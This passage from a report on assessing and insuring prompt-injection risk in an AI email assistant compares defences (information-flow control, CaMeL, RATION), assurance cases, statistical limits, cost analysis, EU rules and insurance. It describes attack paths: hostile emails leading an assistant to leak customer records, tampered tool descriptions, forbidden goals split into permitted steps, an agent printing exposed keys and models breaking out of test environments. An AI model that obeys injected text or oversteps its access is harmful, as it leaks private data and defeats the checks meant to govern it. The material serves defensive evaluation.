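The difficulty is that labels spread. Once the assistant in deployment B has read a stranger's email, everything it writes in reply may count as untrusted. A strict policy would then block every ordinary reply along with the attack.

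In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this spread in groups of agents, without using a language model. An agent that received sensitive data kept that data's label for the rest of the task. When four of a task's 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of labelled tool calls by about five percentage points compared with direct links. Splitting the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the spread. Some spread remained even in the ideal layout, so they conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. They measured only the spread of labels, not task failures.

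Tests with language models show how much less useful an agent can become when its design rules out attacks. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans its actions before it reads untrusted data. Only four attacks succeeded against this design without information-flow control, and none succeeded in 949 runs with it. With the control, the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, so the company would have lost almost half of the agent's completed tasks to stop four attacks.

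The reduction in completed tasks also depends on the tasks and the comparison. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures in which CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from, completed 77% of tasks under attack on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with a different model and found that it reduced completion from 58.2% to 42.8% under attack, and from 86.0% to 42.5% without attacks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must adapt their plans to what they find, CaMeL completed none of the tasks. *RATION* promotes a rival defence, so an independent test would be more convincing.

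Other designs do better. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent recover, rather than abandon the task, when a label blocks an action. It reports 64.2% to 91% of tasks completed, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that information-flow control cut the number of human approvals by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, compared with a secure agent that relies on approval alone, without reducing the share of tasks completed. A company that already asks employees to approve every outgoing email could therefore save work by adopting information-flow control.

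### Setting out the claim

A statement such as "the design prevents data leaks" is too vague to check. Engineers use a format called an assurance case for safety-critical systems, which separates a claim from the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it. Suppose the company keeps both of deployment B's tools but restricts each with ordinary software.

| Part | Content for deployment B |
|---|---|
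| Claim | Text in an incoming email cannot make the assistant send one customer's records to anyone else |
| Argument | The search tool returns only records from the open case. The email tool sends only to the address on file for that case. The assistant has no other way to send data out |
| Evidence | The account's permissions, the code of both checks, a list of all tools and network connections, and the results of direct tests |
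| Assumptions | The software opens the right case, the address on file belongs to the customer, and attackers can't change the checks or their settings |

The claim deliberately excludes a misleading reply to the right customer, which needs its own entry in the risk assessment. A reviewer can challenge the claim's specific assumptions. For example, if a caller can persuade support staff to change the address on file, an attacker could have a customer's records sent to the new address without defeating either check.

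In the direct tests, the tester makes the tool calls, so no clever injection is needed. The tester asks the search tool for a record from another case, then calls the email tool with an outside address. Both calls must fail, but an ordinary reply must still go through, because a broken tool would also reject every call. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses a similar approach, inserting the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, as though the attacker fully controlled the model.

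Such a test either passes or fails, and another assessor should get the same result. Unlike an attack success rate, the result doesn't depend on how susceptible the model is to injections, so a new model shouldn't change it. The team can run the test automatically after every change to the software, permissions or settings. The team should vary the inputs, for example with several recipients, a copied address or a malformed case number, because the check responds the same way each time the same call is repeated.

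Combinations of settings need testing too. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which covers the software that connects a model to its tools, describes cases where a rule that allows an action overrides one that forbids it. It proposes a test of every combination of rule types and modes, which passes only if the strictest refusal always takes precedence.

### What breaks the claim

All of these tests can pass even if the claim is false, because the argument may leave out a path. For example, an employee might have pasted another customer's details into the notes of the open case, and the search tool would return them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes two gaps in systems that check one action at a time. An agent can split a forbidden goal into steps that are each permitted, and it can pass data it is allowed to read to another agent inside a prompt. Narisetty and colleagues report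 that CaMeL's developers also found two indirect ways to leak data from their own system.

Even a sound argument that a design rules out an attack can fail if the system is misconfigured. In the coding-agent study, Dhuri planned four boundaries but accidentally left four companies' access keys where every agent could read them, and one agent printed them all. No agent used another company's key, but the exposed keys had added an unplanned fifth boundary to the test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations from misconfigured test environments.

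New tools are easy to overlook because the old tests keep passing. Suppose the company gives the assistant a calendar tool that can invite guests. An invitation can carry text to any address, so the assistant has a new way to send data out, and the third sentence of the argument is no longer true. The test suite should compare the assistant's tools and connections with the approved list and fail if it finds anything extra. OpenAI recommends recording in advance which changes trigger a new review.

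### Statistical limits on each action

In some tasks, untrusted text has to influence an action. For example, an agent that pays invoices has to take the amount from a document someone else wrote. For these tasks, a team might accept a small, stated error rate instead of claiming that no errors can occur.

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting such a limit. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, apply it to the separate fields of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and body. A detector scores how strongly untrusted text seems to have influenced each field, and the system allows fields that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the team needs n past fields and has to know which ones an attacker had changed. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

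(number of attacker-changed fields allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 499 past recipient fields and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most four changed recipients, because (4 + 1) / 500 is 1%. This guarantees that the next recipient field has at most a 1% chance of being both changed and allowed, on average over the possible sets of past data. With only 50 past fields, the method cannot guarantee a limit below about 2%, even if the threshold lets no changed field through.

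The limit should apply to each kind of field separately. In the tests by Rahman and colleagues, about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account. A 1% limit across all fields would therefore allow errors in up to about 8% of the target fields, where mistakes do the most harm.

Even a limit on recipients can be misleading, because its denominator includes ordinary emails. If attackers tamper with one recipient in 1,000, the company meets a 1% limit even when every attack succeeds. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that counts only attacked fields, which is closer to what the company needs to know.

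The guarantee assumes that future fields resemble past ones, specifically that they are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Attackers who adapt to the detector deliberately break this assumption. If the probability of any event differs by no more than 10 percentage points between past and future fields (a total variation distance of at most 0.1), the 1% limit rises to 11%. New labelled data can restore the guarantee, but only for attacks like those in the new data.

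In the study's tests under changed conditions, the method kept target errors within a 2% limit even without new data. However, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 35.1% with no defense to 9.9% when the system rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. Rahman and colleagues estimated these figures from recorded runs, so they don't show how an agent would have responded to a rejection. The guarantee also doesn't cover the choice of tool, the order of calls or leaks through low-risk fields such as the body of an email.

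### RATION's limits on a whole task

Limits on single actions also miss harm that builds up across actions. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Their RATION system, proposed in October 2026, therefore also limits what an agent does over a whole task.

Some of RATION's limits, such as an allowed recipient or a maximum payment, come from the user's request. A language model extracts these, and an ordinary program blocks any tool call that breaks them. Other limits come from records of similar tasks. RATION blocks tools that such tasks don't normally use, and it counts tool calls, calls that change something, and tokens. If a count passes the 95th percentile of past runs, RATION pauses the agent, asks it to reconsider, and raises that limit by half.

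| Benchmark | Attack success without and with RATION | Ordinary tasks completed without and with RATION |
|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% and 16.5% | 80.7% and 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% and 1.4% | 68.3% and 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% and 0.0% | 86.0% and 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% and 0.0% | 77.8% and 80.0% |

These losses of usefulness are much smaller than CaMeL's in the same study. Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request, which alone lowered attack success on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. In deployment B, RATION can block every other recipient when an employee asks the assistant to reply to a named customer. But if the assistant answers incoming mail automatically, there may be no such request to take a limit from.

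RATION calls its method "quantitative risk-based access control", but it adds up calls and tokens, not expected losses. Stealing a customer record may take only one search and one email, well within the normal range for a support task. A limit of 10 calls also rises to 15 after the first pause and about 22 after the second, so it slows a manipulated agent without stopping it.

Attacks optimised against RATION succeeded 12.0% or 15.7% of the time on part of DTap, depending on the method. Most of the successful attacks exploited the descriptions that tell a model what each tool does, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When Du and colleagues added a check that restores the original descriptions, both rates fell to 1.2%. A company whose tools come from outside suppliers should therefore list the integrity of those descriptions as an assumption in its assurance case, and test it whenever a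 supplier updates a tool.

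## Choosing a method and reporting the result

A team should choose its method by looking first at the decision the result has to support. Schroeder and colleagues make this point about security measurement in general. An organisation that wants an industry certificate, for example, has different needs from one that wants to cut costs. Decisions about AI controls differ in a similar way:

- **Ranking two controls for one deployment.** The team needs to know which control leaves the smaller loss. If both act only on the probability of success, the number of attempts and the loss per success are the same for each, so a side-by-side attack test may be enough.
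- **Approving a release.** The person who signs needs to know the worst outcome that is still possible. A single working attack that emails out customer records can be reason enough to refuse, even if most attacks fail.
- **Setting a budget.** The team needs the benefit in dollars, or at least good evidence that it exceeds the price.
- **Pricing insurance.** An insurer needs the frequency and size of losses across many customers, and the chance that many of them suffer a loss at once.

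The table compares the methods on these terms. "Agreement" is how far two assessors are likely to reach the same result.

| Method | Inputs | Agreement | Transfer to another deployment | Decisions it supports | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack tests | A copy of the deployment, attackers, a definition of success | High for fixed attacks, lower for skilled testers | Poor, because models, tools and settings change the rate | Ranking controls, refusing a release | The attacker doesn't adapt to the control |
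| Loss models | Attempts, probability of success, loss per success | Exact for the arithmetic, often poor for the inputs | The formula transfers but the values don't | Budgets, insurance | A guessed frequency looks like a measurement |
| Written ratings | Attack paths, defined levels, reasons | Better for large differences than for close ones | The reasons may transfer, but the rating needs checking | Choosing which risk to deal with first | One level hides large differences |
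| Fixed-rule scores | Permitted evidence, scoring rules | Exact for the calculation, moderate for the scores people enter | Easy to compare, but local facts are missing | Checking many systems against a minimum | A weak control scores well |
| Design claims | Permissions, code, a list of tools, direct tests | High for the direct tests | Only where every assumption still holds | Approving a release, removing an attack path | The argument leaves out a path |

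### Agreement and local facts

Fixed rules help assessors agree by limiting what they look at. Suppose a checklist has assessors check whether a filter scans the text of incoming email. Two assessors of deployment B would answer yes and give the filter the same score. Neither would record that the assistant also opens attachments, which cut the filter's benefit from 50% to 25% in the earlier example. If the assessors could explore the deployment freely, they would agree less often, since one might find the attachments and the other might miss them. But the one who found them would have the most important fact for judging the filter's benefit.

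A company with 300 AI systems may still prefer the checklist, because it can't study every system closely and needs scores it can compare. Fixed rules also make it harder for an assessor to pick only the facts that favour a product. But they don't guarantee that assessors will agree, as the 60% match between the two assessors of KServe and vLLM showed.

The team can get some of both benefits by fixing the questions and leaving the answers open. If the instruction is "list every route by which outsiders' text reaches the model, and include the evidence", all assessors have to check for routes such as file attachments, but nobody has decided in advance how much each route matters. The team should also define what counts as a successful attack before testing, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the result.

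### Deciding without a single estimate

The team can sometimes choose between controls without estimating the expected loss. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that matters and better in at least one. Suppose two filters cost the same, interfere equally with ordinary email and stop the same attacks in email text, but only one also scans attachments. The team should choose that one, however many attacks it expects. In the return-on-control study, redaction dominated guardrails on the measured counts. It let through no more attacks of each kind than guardrails did, at the same assumed price, so no change to the loss values or attack frequencies could put guardrails ahead.

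Dominance is easy to claim too soon. Limiting the assistant to the open case doesn't dominate the filter, even though it does far more to prevent leaks. A hostile email could still make the assistant send a fraudulent message to the customer in that case, and the filter might stop some of those emails.

Ranges can also be enough to choose between controls. If the team is confident that the filter removes 10% to 40% of the expected loss from leaks and the restriction removes 90% to 99%, the restriction does better against leaks even at the bottom of its range. The team can compare the two without knowing the number of attempts, because that number multiplies both results equally.

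To decide whether a control is worth its price, the team can work backwards from the price. Suppose the filter costs $30,000 a year, including staff time, and a successful attack on deployment B costs $200,000. To break even, the filter must prevent 30,000 / 200,000 = 0.15 successful attacks a year, or about one every seven years. As a share of the loss:

Reduction needed = yearly cost of the control / expected yearly loss without it

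| Successful attacks expected per year without the filter | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Impossible, since even a perfect filter saves only $20,000 |
| 0.15 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.5% |

At the 25% reduction found earlier, the filter pays for itself if the company would otherwise suffer more than 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the supplier's 90% were correct, that threshold would be about 0.17. Which estimate is right therefore affects the decision to buy only if the company would otherwise suffer between 0.17 and 0.6 successful attacks a year. It matters much more for the remaining risk. If two successful attacks a year are expected without the filter, the remaining annual loss is $300,000 at a 25% reduction and $40,000 at 90%.

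The frequency of successful attacks is therefore the fact to investigate. The team's experts expected 2 to 50 attempts a year, with 10% to 40% succeeding. Under the same lognormal assumptions, that gives a 90% range of about 0.35 to 12 successful attacks a year. The break-even point of 0.6 is near the bottom of that range. The experts' range for the loss per success, $40,000 to $1 million, adds more uncertainty. When all three ranges are combined, there is about an 80% chance that a 25% reduction is worth at least $30,000 a year.

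Inspecting a month of incoming email could settle the question if attacks are common. Finding two hostile emails that work on a copy of the unprotected assistant would put the rate well above 0.6 a year. Finding none would be weak evidence, because even at 0.6 a year the company would have a 95% chance of seeing none in a month. It would need about five years without one to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.6. The supplier may be able to help, since one month of records from 60 customers also adds up to five years. That works only if those customers attract similar attackers and the supplier looks equally hard for attacks that got through.

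The answer also depends on what the company does first. If it first limits the assistant to the open case, the filter would have to prevent 15 leaks a year, at $2,000 each, to pay for itself.

Break-even analysis compares averages, so a company that could not survive one very large loss might reasonably pay more for a control than the expected saving, as people do when they insure a house.

### A one-page report for deployment B

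Schroeder and colleagues recommend recording every measure in a standard format, with fields such as scope, formula, evidence, data source and date. The scope should distinguish the measured risk from the total risk. They also suggest that, where possible, different people should collect and own the data. This is a reason to have someone other than the filter's supplier run the tests.

The following report applies these ideas to the filter. All entries are illustrative, and the test results match the rates used earlier.

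| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy the email filter for deployment B at $30,000 a year |
| Date and versions | 7 October 2026; exact versions of the model, the filter and the assistant's software; thinking on |
| Tools and permissions | Searches all customer records and emails any address, without human approval |
| Data and untrusted content | Can read all customer records. Outsiders can write email text, attachments and parts of customer records |
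| Attacker assumptions | A stranger who knows the company uses a filter, has two days, and sees only the assistant's replies |
| Tests | An independent tester adapted the attacks separately with the filter off and on. In email text, successes fell from 40 of 200 attempts to 20 of 200. In attachments, 20 of 100 attempts succeeded both times. With the filter on, the assistant handled 495 of 500 ordinary emails properly |
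| Estimated effect | 50% fewer successes through email text (95% interval: 18% to 70%). About 25% fewer overall if half of all attempts use attachments |
| Rating and reasons | High risk before and after. The filter doesn't scan attachments, and attackers can reword emails |
| Untested paths | Instructions planted in customer records; fraudulent messages to customers |
| Confidence | High that attachments bypass the filter; moderate in the effect on email text, because attempts by one tester may resemble one another; low in the number of attacks per year |
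| Recommendation | Limit the assistant to the open case first, then reconsider the filter for fraudulent messages |
| Reassess if | The model, filter, tools, permissions or data change; an attack succeeds; or six months pass |

The interval in the report affects the decision to buy the filter. If the filter stops only 18% of attacks in email text, it stops about 9% overall, and it would pay for itself only if there were more than about 1.7 successful attacks a year. A finance director who expects one a year could accept every test result in the report and still use it to argue against the filter.

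"90% reduction" could describe the same filter if it blocked 90 of the supplier's 100 test emails. The team could add that result to the row on tests, noting that the emails were a fixed set. But someone who saw only the percentage wouldn't know that attachments bypass the filter, and might approve wider access. If the company later gave the assistant a new tool, the percentage alone wouldn't show that the filter needed another test.

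### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice shows what kinds of risk estimate a regulator may accept. According to the European Commission, developers of the most advanced models can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to developers of models with "systemic risk". Its chairs assumed while drafting it that there would be only about 5 to 15 such companies. A company that uses one of these models in an email assistant has no obligations under the chapter, but it can borrow the approach.

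The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimates can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so developers who can't justify a number can use words. They may use a score such as "moderate", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. A blocked-email rate would not be enough because it measures neither the probability of harm nor its severity.

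Developers must also justify their conclusion that a risk is acceptable, whichever format they use. They must include a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for attackers who bypass or disable a safeguard. The margin must be appropriate, but the chapter doesn't specify its size. In deployment B, the team could apply the same idea by basing its decision on the 9% reduction at the bottom of the interval instead of the 25% estimate.

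The developer's report must describe the limits of each safeguard and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the regulator can interpret the results independently. Developers must update the report when they have good reason to think a change has seriously undermined their justification. The chapter's examples include access to new tools, new uses, and serious incidents or near misses. For their most capable models, developers must normally send an update at least every six months.

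### How insurers treated AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Many insurers responded to AI by getting permission to exclude it from their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, cites news reporting that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. Standard wording for such an exclusion took effect in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, general liability policies with this wording don't cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

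An insurer won't necessarily use an approved exclusion. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) describes the standard exclusion as optional and argues that traditional policies still cover many AI losses. CSIS reports that the insurer AIG secured the option but has no current plans to apply it. But the market is changing quickly. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked their cover.

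A leak of customer records from deployment B would more naturally fall under a cyber policy, which may not mention AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, and point out that a claim for prompt injection could depend on whether the attack counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System". The attacker in deployment B only sends an email, and the assistant uses access the company gave it, so an insurer could dispute the claim. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also narrow cover through definitions and interpretation, which a company may discover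 only when it makes a claim. The company should therefore describe this exact attack to its insurer before renewing.

The company can't count on recovering the loss from its model supplier either. CSIS quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit OpenAI's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that had paid $20,000 could recover at most $20,000 of a $200,000 loss under those terms.

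Insurers are missing the same inputs as the company's team. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market in which most answers were based on opinion, because insurers collected little data on how customers use AI. CSIS says generative AI fails three tests of insurability outright, but it gives two different lists of them. Both lists include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's inability to see what its customers are doing. The third test is the frequency of losses in one list and their average size in the other. The AI-related losses that CSIS describes range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

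An insurer would need more than good estimates for each customer, because many companies use the same few models. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $200,000 loss in a year, so it expects to pay $2 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payments will exceed $4 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the losses instead come from a flaw in a shared model that hits all 1,000 customers at once, on average once in 100 years, the expected payment is still $2 million a year, but the insurer owes $200 million in the year it happens. A control that halves every customer's chance of a loss would halve the expected payment in both cases, but in the second case the insurer would still owe $200 million once in 200 years on average.

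Insurers that offer AI cover want evidence they can check. CSIS reports that Beazley asks structured questions about AI governance, and that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it evaluated itself. Hindustan Times reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulated tests of how likely errors are, and that Munich Re's policy for model errors pays up to $50 million. The one-page report could help the company answer an insurer's questions, but the insurer may still want to run its own tests.

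Some in the industry think exclusions are a mistake. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would increase disputes, and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer did so. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data and standards. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind that report, sells AI insurance, so it also has a commercial interest.

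Leung and colleagues are more cautious about systems like deployment B, which combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. They place this combination outside conventional insurance and recommend "controls before coverage". Their study coded insurers' public statements, not the claims they pay, so it doesn't show that every insurer would refuse deployment B. But it gives the company another reason to restrict which records the assistant can read and where it can send email before seeking insurance.
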